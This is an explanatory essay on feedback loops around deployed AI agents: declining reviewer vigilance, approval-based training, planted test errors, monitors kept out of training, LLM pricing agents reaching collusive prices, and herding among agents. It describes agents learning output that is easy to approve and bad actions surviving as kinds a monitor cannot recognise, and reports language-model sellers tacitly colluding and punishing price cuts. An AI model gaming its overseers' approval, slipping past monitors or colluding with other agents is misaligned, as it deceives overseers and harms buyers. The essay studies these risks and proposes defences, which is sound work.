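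A constant error in the observations is worse than either, because no choice of a removes it. An overseer who always underestimates the problem by the same amount will steer the system to a setting that is wrong by that amount, and will see nothing left to correct. Declining vigilance produces this kind of error, because missed faults consistently make the problem look smaller than it is.

### What happens when errors become rare

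In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, much as a baggage screener looks for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

Automation adds a further problem, because people learn to leave the checking to the machine. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do two tasks in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing. The difference disappeared when monitoring the system was their only task. This is encouraging for full-time reviewers, but less so for most users of AI agents, who have other work to do.

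Expertise offers some protection against *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time when the supplied rating was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 46%.

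A hypothetical example shows how much a decline in vigilance could matter. An agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are bad, and a reviewer catches 80% of the bad ones. The developer then improves the agent so that only 10 actions are bad, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 30% of them.

| Hypothetical case | Bad actions | Share caught | Corrections | Bad actions that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
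| Original agent | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| Improved agent, same vigilance | 10 | 80% | 8 | 2 |
| Improved agent, lower vigilance | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Half-improved agent, lower vigilance | 25 | 30% | 7.5 | 17.5 |

The agent makes 80% fewer mistakes, but the number that reach the world falls by only 30%. Corrections available for training fall from 40 to 3. A manager who saw only the corrections would conclude that the agent had improved about 13-fold rather than fivefold.

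Still, the improved agent can't be worse than the original on this count. It makes 10 mistakes in total, and 10 used to slip through, so even a reviewer who caught nothing would only bring the number back to where it started. The last row is more worrying. If the agent improves by half and the reviewer relaxes just as much, more mistakes slip through than before. A moderate improvement can therefore be more dangerous than a large one, if it is enough to win people's trust. (All of this counts every mistake equally, and the ones that survive an improvement may be subtler or more harmful.)

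A reviewer's catch rate can also fall while they remain alert and careful. Suppose the reviewer judges how suspicious each action seems on a numerical scale. Good actions average 0 and bad ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the reviewer stops anything above 1.16, they catch 80% of bad actions and wrongly stop 12% of good ones. When bad actions fall from 5% to 1% of the total, a reviewer who weighs the two kinds of mistake as before should raise the threshold to 1.98. They then catch 51% of bad actions and wrongly stop 2.4% of good ones. So more than half of the fall from 80% to 30% could come from an alert reviewer adjusting sensibly to better output. More rest wouldn't reverse that part of the fall, but instructions to treat missed bad actions as more serious might.

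### Losing the skill to check

Lisanne Bainbridge described the longer-term problem in 1983. Automation takes over routine work and leaves people to handle rare emergencies, but they need the routine work to maintain the skills that emergencies require. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to people who oversee AI agents.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths that might become cancer. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres began using AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures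 before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it.

A six-point fall is large, but the study was observational. After the AI arrived, the centres randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, according to the date of the examination. But the comparison between the periods before and after its arrival was not randomised, so the later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in total after the AI arrived, which could have made doctors hurry. The detection rate with the AI was only about 25%, below the rate before it arrived. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the AI should have made up for at least some of it, so I suspect the patients or the workload changed too. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive without the familiar highlights.

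Mitchell and colleagues also cite less direct evidence, including signs of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but this is little help in predicting whether a reviewer will spot a bad command. Their worry about beginners seems stronger to me. An experienced programmer can lose some skill and still recognise faulty code, while someone who has always delegated the task may never learn to recognise it.

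### What users of coding agents do

Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask for permission before they act. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests. A rate this high could mean that users approve requests without checking them, or that most of the requests are fine. In the hypothetical example, if neither reviewer stops a good action, the vigilant one approves 96% of actions and the relaxed one approves 99.7%. A developer who saw only the approval rate rise from 96% to 99.7% couldn't tell whether the agent's actions had improved or the checking had become worse.

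Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users with different amounts of experience. Newer users let the agent run without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

In Baum and Laux's terms, these users moved from being a gate to being a switch. That could be an improvement, since a person who stops approving harmless file edits has more attention for actions that could do harm. It could also reflect misplaced trust. The interruptions show that experienced users were still watching at least some of the time, but not what share of the agent's errors they caught. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which would lead to more interruptions even if they were no more vigilant.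 People who had a bad experience early may have stopped using the agent before they reached 750 sessions.

Interviews give some idea of what people check. Mitchell and colleagues describe a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These assumptions save a lot of time and are usually right, so they would be hard to give up.

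### When approvals become training data

So far the influence runs from the agent to the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues propose that it can also run back, and so form a feedback loop:

1. An agent's output is usually good and there is a lot of it, so the overseer pays less attention.
2. The overseer approves more actions without checking them properly.
3. The developer treats these approvals as evidence of success and trains on them.
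4. Training favours output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans.
5. That output makes careful checking even less likely.

They call this a *potential* feedback loop, and their paper contains no new data. Research on older automation supports the first two steps well, but studies of AI agents offer much less support. The third step is plausible, because developers already train chat assistants on users' ratings, and Mitchell and colleagues note that companies often evaluate deployed agents by users' behaviour. But training on a thumbs-up for a chat reply is different from training on a click that lets an agent continue, and their argument about such clicks is conditional. The fourth step extends what we know about flattery in chat assistants to agents' plans and summaries. Nobody seems to have tested the fifth step or the loop as a whole.

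Even with careless approval, training still favours good actions as long as the reviewer approves them more often than bad ones, as with a frozen reward model. But carelessness slows the agent's correction because it narrows the gap between the two approval rates, from 80 to 30 percentage points if the hypothetical reviewer approves every good action.

Training on human approval can favour worse actions only if approval depends on something other than quality. Suppose a hasty reviewer approves 90% of sound plans that list their own risks, because the lists prompt questions. The same reviewer approves 95% of flawed plans that are short and confident. Training on those approvals would favour the flawed plans. This seems quite likely for some kinds of work, since people prefer fluent and agreeable answers. A developer could measure how often it happens with agents by having independent experts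 recheck a random sample of approved actions.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that preference-based training can be part of oversight only if developers audit approvals against an independent measure of how good the oversight was. The audit would be an anchor in the sense used earlier, because neither the agent nor the tired reviewer could shift it.

### Test cases and rotation

One remedy is to plant known errors in the work and see whether the reviewer catches them. Mitchell and colleagues call these *canaries*, and suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Airports have long done this by projecting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

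In the hypothetical example, suppose the developer adds 40 planted errors to the improved agent's 1,000 actions. About 5% of what the reviewer sees is then bad, as it was originally. If rarity alone caused the fall in vigilance, the reviewer would again catch 80% of errors and miss only 2 of the 10 real ones. The developer can also measure vigilance directly, from the share of planted errors the reviewer catches. With 40 planted errors, this estimate has a standard error of about 6 to 7 percentage points, which is easily small enough to tell 80% from 30%.

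The planted errors must never take effect, and they have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot only the planted ones. If errors seem common again and reviewers become more suspicious as a result, they will also stop more good actions. In the earlier calculation, returning to the old threshold would raise the number of good actions stopped from about 23 to about 122. Mitchell and colleagues add that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against staff. I still think planting errors is the most useful remedy, because without it nobody knows whether the others are working.

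Shorter shifts, enforced breaks and rotation between identical jobs should help with fatigue, but they won't fix the effect of rarity, because a rested reviewer will still see very few errors. Moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task is more promising, because it also keeps their skills in use. The colonoscopy result gives some reason to do this, though the study didn't test it. The drawback is that people must do some work the AI system would do faster, and organisations under pressure will be tempted to drop the unassisted work first.

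### Better interfaces

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. They argue that a pause button is useless to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it. They also argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. They want agents to have deliberate points of friction where users can inspect or redirect the work, although companies usually sell agents on how smoothly they run.

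An interface could make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, which prevents the recommendation from becoming their starting point. But Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A developer that adjusts its product to user satisfaction may therefore remove this step, much as training on ratings can reward flattery.

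In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. The tutors' job included reviewing at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and didn't know whether their feedback made any difference. In week 9, the researchers added features such as a filter for choosing which conversations to review, a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors, and comments on the tutors' feedback. They also changed the assistant's instructions once, based on what the tutors had written.

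The filter made the work more stimulating, and the sharing page created what one tutor called "a sense of community". Ratings of mastery rose for all but one tutor. But the tutors still doubted that their interventions mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't fix this if overseers never see the effects of what they do. The study measured how the work felt, not how many errors the tutors caught, and eight people are too few for statistical tests.

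The lecturer reasonably held back the feedback to check its quality before it affected students. The tutors therefore worked in an open loop for most of the term, which protected the assistant from bad feedback but discouraged the tutors. Closing the loop quickly would motivate overseers more but also let their mistakes into the system sooner. A developer could avoid part of this trade-off by showing each reviewer what happened to their corrections, including the rejected ones, before any reach the model.

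### Asking an expert only when needed

Another approach is to show people fewer cases. In *learned deferral*, a system learns when to act alone and when to hand a case to a person. *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains groups of language-model agents to do this using two loops. In the inner loop, reinforcement learning improves the decision to defer, with a reward that includes a penalty for asking. In the outer loop, the expert's answers become training examples, so the agents get better at the kinds of problems they handed over. The paper reports better results than advanced multi-agent systems on difficult mathematics and problem-solving benchmarks.

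Deferral could help the expert stay vigilant because bad actions make up a larger share of what they review. Suppose the improved agent in the hypothetical example defers 50 of its 1,000 actions, including 7 of the 10 bad ones. About one in seven of the actions the expert reviews is now bad, and if this keeps the catch rate at 80%, they catch 5.6 of the 7. Including the three that were never deferred, about 4.4 bad actions slip through, compared with 7 when the relaxed reviewer had to check everything. The expert also reviews only a twentieth as many actions.

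But the expert never sees the three bad actions outside the deferred group. The agent was wrongly confident about these, and the outer loop can't correct them because it learns only from cases the agent hands over. A recommender system that gets feedback only on what it recommends has the same gap. The obvious fix is to send the expert a random sample of the other cases too. As the agents learn, they will probably also defer less, which leaves the expert with less practice on a harder set of problems. Benchmarks with known answers can't show this effect, because it depends on how a real expert changes over months.

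### Thresholds that adjust themselves

A system can also adjust how cautious it is as results come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several overseers score each action an agent might take. The more these scores differ from the scores for a safe default action, the larger the penalty. The system picks the action with the highest value after subtracting λ times the penalty, so a larger λ makes it more cautious. After each action it observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and updates λ:

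new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the average loss the user is willing to accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset one bad one. If the default is safe and a large enough λ always leads the system to choose it, the average loss eventually falls to α or below, whatever situations the agent meets.

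Suppose λ starts at 0 and 0.8 is enough to guarantee the default. With η = 0.1, the average loss after 1,000 actions can exceed the target by at most 0.9 percentage points. If reports of harm arrive up to 50 actions late, this limit is 5 points higher after 1,000 actions, but only 0.5 points higher after 10,000. Random noise in the reports also averages out, but a consistent error doesn't, for the same reason as in the simple control loop.

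The rule controls only the harm that somebody observes, which matters if the reports come from a person whose vigilance is falling. With a target of 1%, the true rate of harm can reach 1.25% if the reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, and 3.3% if the reviewer catches 30%. When the reviewer starts to miss more harmful actions, the system receives fewer reports of harm, so it lowers λ and becomes less cautious.

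Overman and Bayati tested the method on text-based adventure games in which players can lie, steal or hurt others. In one game, with targets of 5%, 10% and 15%, the measured rates of avoidable violations were 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty. Language models played the overseers and also judged the violations, so the experiment doesn't include human fatigue. The researchers also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. It can learn only after some losses have occurred, and some kinds of harm are too serious to allow even once.

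### Keeping the monitor out of training

All these remedies become less informative if the developer trains on the same signal it uses to check the system. The alternative, which OpenAI described in September 2026, is to keep a monitoring signal out of training.

Training an agent on a monitor's verdicts makes the monitor a less reliable measure of the agent's behaviour, much as a test is less reliable when students have already practised its questions. Suppose an agent takes 100 bad actions and a monitor catches 80. If the developer trains the agent on the monitor's verdicts until the monitor catches nothing, up to 20 bad actions may remain, all of kinds the monitor can't recognise. The monitor would also report zero for a perfect agent, so its count can't distinguish the two. If the developer instead reduces bad actions by other means, the monitor should still catch roughly 80% of those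 that remain, so a falling count is evidence of improvement.

With this separation, the developer gives up 80 corrections that could have made the agent better. Giving up corrections is harder when they are already scarce, as with the 3 in the hypothetical example. One compromise is to divide the reviewers at random, train on one group's verdicts and use the other group's only for measurement. This works less well if both groups miss the same things.

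The signal can also influence training indirectly. If a developer tries twenty versions of an agent and releases the one that raises the fewest alarms, this choice will favour versions whose faults the monitor misses, even though no version was trained on the alarms. Developers would reduce this effect by limiting how often they consult the monitor when choosing between versions.

Keeping a human monitor's judgments out of an agent's training protects that signal from the training, but it doesn't prevent the monitor from getting bored. If the agent improves for other reasons, the monitor will see fewer errors and may stop looking carefully. The developer therefore still needs to plant errors to find out how much the monitor is missing, and must keep those planted errors out of training as well.

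## What do deployed agents do to one another in markets and groups?

An overseer who watches one agent can miss how several agents affect one another. When companies deploy many agents, each one's environment includes the others, even if nobody trained them together or meant them to interact. Pricing is the best-studied case, with a well-developed theory, many simulations and some data from real petrol stations.

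### The temptation to undercut

Many of the simulations use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In its two-seller version, each product costs 1 to supply, and both sellers set their prices simultaneously in every period. Buyers tend to choose the cheaper product, and some buy nothing if both are expensive. If each seller charges its most profitable price given the other's, both charge 1.47, which is the Nash equilibrium, or *competitive price*. A single owner of both products would charge 1.92, the *monopoly price*.

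Each seller earns 0.223 per period at the competitive price and 0.338 at the monopoly price. But if one seller cuts its price to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92, the first earns 0.412 and the second only 0.201. The second can deter such cuts by responding with low prices of its own. Keeping prices high in this way, without any agreement, is called *tacit collusion*.

Let δ be what a unit of profit in the next period is worth today. If the rival responds to any cut by charging the competitive price forever, cutting doesn't pay as long as:

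δ ≥ (0.412 − 0.338)/(0.412 − 0.223) ≈ 0.39

With four sellers, the same calculation gives a threshold of 0.56. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to rivals that may not notice a price cut. With two sellers, if the rival notices only one price cut in ten, the threshold rises from 0.39 to 0.87.

Keppo and colleagues set δ at 0.95 for patient sellers, so high prices are possible in all these cases. But charging the competitive price in every period is also an equilibrium. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that the theory doesn't predict which outcome a particular learning process will reach.

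### How separate learners reach high prices

Calvano and colleagues gave each seller its own *Q-learning* algorithm, which estimates the long-run profit from each price the seller could charge, given each possible combination of prices in the previous period. After charging a price, the algorithm moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards the profit just earned plus the discount factor δ times the highest estimate for the new combination of prices. It tries random prices often at first and less often over time.

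The sellers consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, although they never communicated. The table makes this possible because it lets a seller respond differently to low and high prices. If seller A usually responds to a price cut by cutting its own price, seller B's estimate of the value of cutting comes to include the low profits that follow, so B stops cutting. Calvano and colleagues found that a price cut led to a limited period of punishment, after which both sellers gradually returned to high prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) ran Q-learners in this market, and prices ended at about 1.80, which is 73% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

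### Punishment or poor exploration?

Other researchers argue that prices can stay high because the learners stop experimenting too early. Suppose two sellers choose between prices of 1.47 and 1.92, and each keeps one profit estimate for each price, regardless of what the rival charged. The last time they tried 1.47, both did so in the same period and earned 0.223 each. They now earn 0.338 each at 1.92. A seller that undercut the other would earn 0.368, but neither discovers this because neither tries 1.47 again. Neither would punish the other for undercutting. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites two studies that trace apparent collusion to insufficient exploration.

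The distinction matters because better learning algorithms should lower prices that depend on poor exploration, but might make punishment more effective. Tran and Yu tested for punishment by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period, and comparing the rival's behaviour in the two versions. A rival that only maximises its current profit would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut. The Q-learners lowered theirs by 1.3 per unit, and the seller that cut its price lost money, which supports the punishment account.

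In a simulated trading market, the same test supported the other account. Q-learners traded almost as cautiously as a cartel would, but when one trader deviated, its rivals didn't respond and the deviation was profitable. Random noise had made bold orders look bad, so the learners had abandoned them too early. Both mechanisms therefore exist, and the market determines which one operates. The pricing result is not quite settled, because researchers still disagree about what a rival's response to a forced price cut shows. The cut may put the rival in a situation it has rarely met, where its estimates are poor, so its low price could be a mistake.

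Poor exploration can also keep prices high for a long time. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard learning algorithms against one another in a harsher market, where the products are identical and the cheaper seller gets every buyer. Of the 21 pairings that didn't include an algorithm called UCB, 20 eventually reached competitive prices. But when neither algorithm used its rival's prices to work out what other choices would have earned, the pair typically needed 600,000 periods, or 68 years if sellers changed prices every hour.

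A no-regret guarantee doesn't rule out high prices in this market, but a stronger guarantee does. Under the stronger one, a learner could not have earned more by switching every use of one price to some other price. Bichler and colleagues cite a proof that two learners with this stronger guarantee end up earning almost nothing above cost.

### Language models as sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish et al., 2024) replaced the Q-learners with pairs of GPT-4 agents. The agents saw up to 100 periods of past prices and their own notes, but not the demand formula, and they couldn't send messages. Nobody told them to collude. Over 300 periods they reached prices above the competitive level, and under one version of the instructions many pairs earned close to monopoly profits. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes this experiment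 and repeats it with a cheaper model.

One version of the instructions told the agents to avoid anything that would undermine profitability. The other mentioned that pricing below a competitor can increase sales, and it led to lower prices. When Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price under the first version and 29% under the second. Almost no runs ended above the monopoly price.

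Keppo and colleagues tested what happens when the sellers differ. Most of their agents used the same open model with 32 billion parameters, and they ran each combination ten times for up to 1,000 periods. A *myopic* agent is told to consider only its current profit. The last column shows how far the price had moved from the competitive level towards the monopoly level.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Share of the gap |
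|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two myopic | 1.47 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0% |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 73% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 32% |
| Two patient, only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 23% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 24% |
| One patient, one smaller patient model | 1.78 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 67% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 100% |
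| Four patient | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 42% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 26% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, while a difference in model size hardly mattered. Adding sellers reduced overcharging less than Keppo and colleagues report. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, but they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Against the correct benchmark, which is 1.31 for five sellers, five sellers charged 15% too much rather than 3%, and four charged 23% too much rather than 11%. The figures for five sellers and for the Q-learner may also be too low, because prices in those markets never settled and the researchers recorded the lowest price in the final period.

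High prices don't always mean successful collusion. When Keppo and colleagues used GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31, well above the monopoly price. That price leaves buyers much worse off, and so many of them leave that each seller earns only about 7% more than at the competitive price.

Telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion lowered the price to 1.04, barely above cost and far below the competitive level. A similar warning in Garra's experiment reduced prices but left some above the competitive level, so the size of the effect seems hard to predict. A simulated regulator that charged sellers the expected damages brought prices in Garra's experiment close to the competitive level.

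### Markets with several different models

Lee put four sellers in each market, using the cheapest models from four companies with reasoning set to its minimum. Lee ran each of the 11 combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column gives the share of the extra monopoly profit that the sellers captured.

| Four sellers | Average price | Share of extra monopoly profit |
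|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The choice of model clearly matters a lot, but mixing models had no consistent effect. Mixed markets captured 31% of the extra profit on average and uniform ones 40%, a difference that could easily be chance. Lee reports that the market with one of each model was significantly less collusive than the uniform markets (p = 0.017). But this was one of seven comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to 0.12, so I would treat the result as a hint.

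These high prices resemble the exploration account, since sellers settled on a price before finding out whether a lower one would be more profitable. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. They lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then mostly stopped changing them, though in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets prices stayed at 3.00. The sellers don't look like a cartel that punishes cheats. After prices mostly stopped changing, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%.

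In mixed markets, sellers that priced slightly below the others earned more. Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which makes it harder to assign responsibility based on who profited.

Fish and colleagues offered evidence that language models punish one another for cutting prices. Their agents charged less after a rival had charged less, and often wrote about avoiding price wars. When the researchers inserted such concerns into an agent's notes, its prices rose. The price matching is weak evidence of punishment, because a seller that only maximises current profit also follows its rival's price. Tran and Yu reproduced the pattern with a myopic agent that had no reason to punish anyone. The inserted notes are stronger evidence that concerns about a price war raise prices, but they don't show that a rival would start one.

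Tran and Yu tested nine agents that had no pricing training or instructions to punish, and judged that only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cuts. GPT-5.2 matched a 10% cut in full, while its myopic version did not. However, only two of GPT-5.2's eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. Qwen3-32B also responded to a cut more strongly than a profit-maximising rival would, but so did its myopic version, so the response was not evidence of punishment.

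### What reinforcement learning adds

Those agents had not been trained on the pricing game. Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, to earn more in the two-seller market. They varied the rival it trained against, then paired the trained model with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | Price against its own copy | Response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
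| A copy of itself | 1.50 | None | Unclear |
| A seller that copies the last price it saw | 2.00 | None | Yes |
| A seller that often undercuts | 2.00 | Matches it | No, in four of nine training runs |

The model trained against a copying rival had learned that the rival would copy its price cuts, so it kept its price high. But it had never seen a rival cut first, so it hadn't learned to respond. Two such models charge cartel prices, although either could profit by undercutting the other. The model trained against an undercutting rival learned to match cuts, the same tit-for-tat strategy that LOLA agents learned in the prisoner's dilemma. The two kinds of pair have almost identical prices and profits, so a regulator looking only at those couldn't tell which pair would punish undercutting.

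Even the matching pair enforces its price only weakly, because that price, 2.00, is above the monopoly price. If one seller cuts by 5% and the other follows, both earn slightly more, and only larger cuts reduce their profits.

A full price war would have stopped the rival from undercutting and earned the model more than matching the rival's cuts did. The model never learned to wage one because it almost never tried. Each training run included about 40,000 responses to a price cut, of which only 5 to 23 were price wars. Q-learners found the strategy in 49 of 50 runs, but with about 30 times as much experience. When the researchers inserted price wars into training, the model learned to wage them, but mostly only in the situations where they had been inserted. Untrained models of up to 32 billion parameters also hardly ever tried a price war, so larger models may not explore better.

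### Evidence from petrol stations

All these sellers are simulated. The main field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The researchers didn't know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for abrupt changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around 2017.

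Margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. Assad and colleagues found that in markets with two stations, margins rose if both adopted it, but not if only one did.

More accurate pricing alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it should also benefit stations without competitors and stations whose competitors have not adopted the software. A station might also adopt the software because of local conditions that affect its margin regardless of the software. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt. This works if those decisions affect a station's margin only through the software.

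Software could also raise margins without learning to punish a rival. If both stations check each other's prices every few minutes and match any cut, a cut wins extra customers only briefly. A simple matching rule could therefore raise margins, but only if both stations used it. The study can't distinguish this from learned collusion. Margins also don't show how close prices came to the monopoly level, which depends on demand. The software of 2017 was not a language model, so the result supports a general concern about pricing software more than any particular simulation.

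### How copying becomes a cascade

Most of the language-model sellers had fixed weights throughout the market, while the history in their context changed. Bichler and colleagues found that what this history contained mattered more than whether the agent chose a single price or a probability for each price. Agents could keep prices high when they saw a raw record of past prices, including their rival's, but prices were much lower when they saw only summaries of their own results.

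Agents can influence one another while sharing much less than a full price history. In Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, agents shared only a count of earlier recommendations. The researchers generated 48 new songs so that none would be in a model's training data. Each agent saw all the titles, picked four songs, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. The agents acted one after another, and each had an invented personality and musical taste.

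For each of 13 models, the researchers created 17 separate "worlds", all of which started with no recommendations:

| Condition | Worlds per model | Agents per world | What agents saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 1,440 | Titles in random order, no counts |
| Weak influence | 8 | 720 | Titles in random order, with counts |
| Strong influence | 8 | 720 | Titles ordered by their counts |

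That makes 168,480 agents. Running the same model in eight worlds shows how much the outcome depends on chance, because the worlds in a condition differ only in their agents' random draws and the history that builds up.

When agents could see counts, every model's recommendations moved away from those it made independently. Hashemi and colleagues compared this shift with a 2006 experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs. On average, the models moved about nine times as far from their independent choices as people did under weak influence, and four times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 moved about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, moved more than eight times as far.

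The worlds also diverged. For all 13 models, when influence was strong, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. Models that scored higher on a general capability index were less susceptible to influence.

In 15 of the 16 worlds where people saw download counts, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. Among the models, the match sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

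The comparison with people is only rough, though, because people heard the songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded them rather than recommending them. Each artificial world also contained copies of a single model, and a more varied population might behave differently, as with the mixed groups that wrote stories. Letting agents pick 12 titles instead of four weakened the herding but didn't remove it.

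### Why fixed weights don't prevent a loop

A simple model shows how this happens without training. Let each new agent follow its own taste with probability 1 − w and the crowd with probability w. If an agent that follows the crowd picks each song in proportion to its current share of recommendations, the expected gap between a song's share and its true appeal shrinks in proportion to:

1/n^(1 − w)

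where n is the number of recommendations so far. Between the 30th recommendation and the 720th, an early error shrinks to 20% of its size if w = 0.5, but only to 73% if w = 0.9. The group is correcting itself in both cases, but in the second an observer might not notice. Hashemi and colleagues likewise caution that their cascades might correct themselves over a longer run.

The result changes if agents favour popular songs more than proportionally. If two songs are equally good and the crowd-followers choose in proportion to the square of each song's share, then at w = 0.8 an equal split is unstable, and one song ends up with about 89% of the recommendations. Adding more agents won't correct this, because 89% is a stable fixed point. Which song gets the larger share depends on the first few choices.

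Each agent in this example keeps applying the same rule to what it reads, and its output changes what the next agent reads. The system's memory is in the counts, so the group can move to a new state while every model's weights stay the same.

Because the loop runs through context, developers can weaken it by changing what agents see. If half the agents in the two-song example can't see the counts, the average weight on the crowd, w, falls from 0.8 to 0.4. An equal split then becomes stable again, because the squared rule has a slope of 2 at that point and the feedback amplifies deviations only if 2w is above 1. But the agents that can't see the counts also lose whatever useful information the crowd has.

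## How can a feedback loop be detected and measured?

Researchers can run a simulated group of agents eight times from the same starting point and see how far the histories diverge, but a deployed system has only one history. Its model also helped produce the data that the developer would use to check the model.

### Why data from inside a loop mislead

Suppose a model values a house at $400,000 when buyers would otherwise pay $500,000. If the seller relies heavily on the model, the house might sell for $420,000. The model then seems to be off by $20,000 rather than $100,000, and the sale enters the next training set as evidence that such houses sell for less. Veprikov and colleagues describe how measured errors can shrink towards zero as this loop repeats, if people follow the predictions closely. Their experiments used only synthetic data, but in practice a falling error may mean either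 that the model has learned more about houses or that sellers rely on it more.

Testing on held-out data doesn't help detect a feedback loop if those data come from the same loop. A recommender gets reactions only to what it recommended, and adding these reactions to the test set biases the evaluation too, as Stoecker and colleagues point out. A performatively stable model, as Perdomo and colleagues define it, is the extreme case, because the data collected while it is deployed can't be used to tell that another model would do better once deployed.

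A prediction can also look wrong because someone acted on it and prevented the outcome. If a model predicts that a pupil will drop out, and the school helps the pupil graduate, the prediction looks like a mistake in the records.

### Two districts with the same crime rate

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police where past records show the most crime. In its simplest model, one officer visits one of two districts each day and has the same chance of finding a crime in either. Only crimes the officer finds enter the records. Suppose district A starts with 6 recorded crimes and district B with 4, perhaps by chance. The table shows the expected records after 100 more discoveries.

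| Where the officer goes | Records in A | Records in B |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often to each district | 56 | 54 |
| In proportion to past records | 66 | 44 |
| Always to the district with more records | 106 | 4 |

Under the proportional rule, the gap grows from 2 recorded crimes to 22, although A's expected share stays at 60%. A forecast that A will have 60% of the next recorded crimes is right on average, so new records seem to confirm it.

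The share in any one city can move far from 60%, because early discoveries attract more patrols. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the first records. If those records are 6 for A and 4 for B, the share has about a 20% chance of ending within five points of the true 50%, and B has a 25% chance of ending up with more patrols than A.

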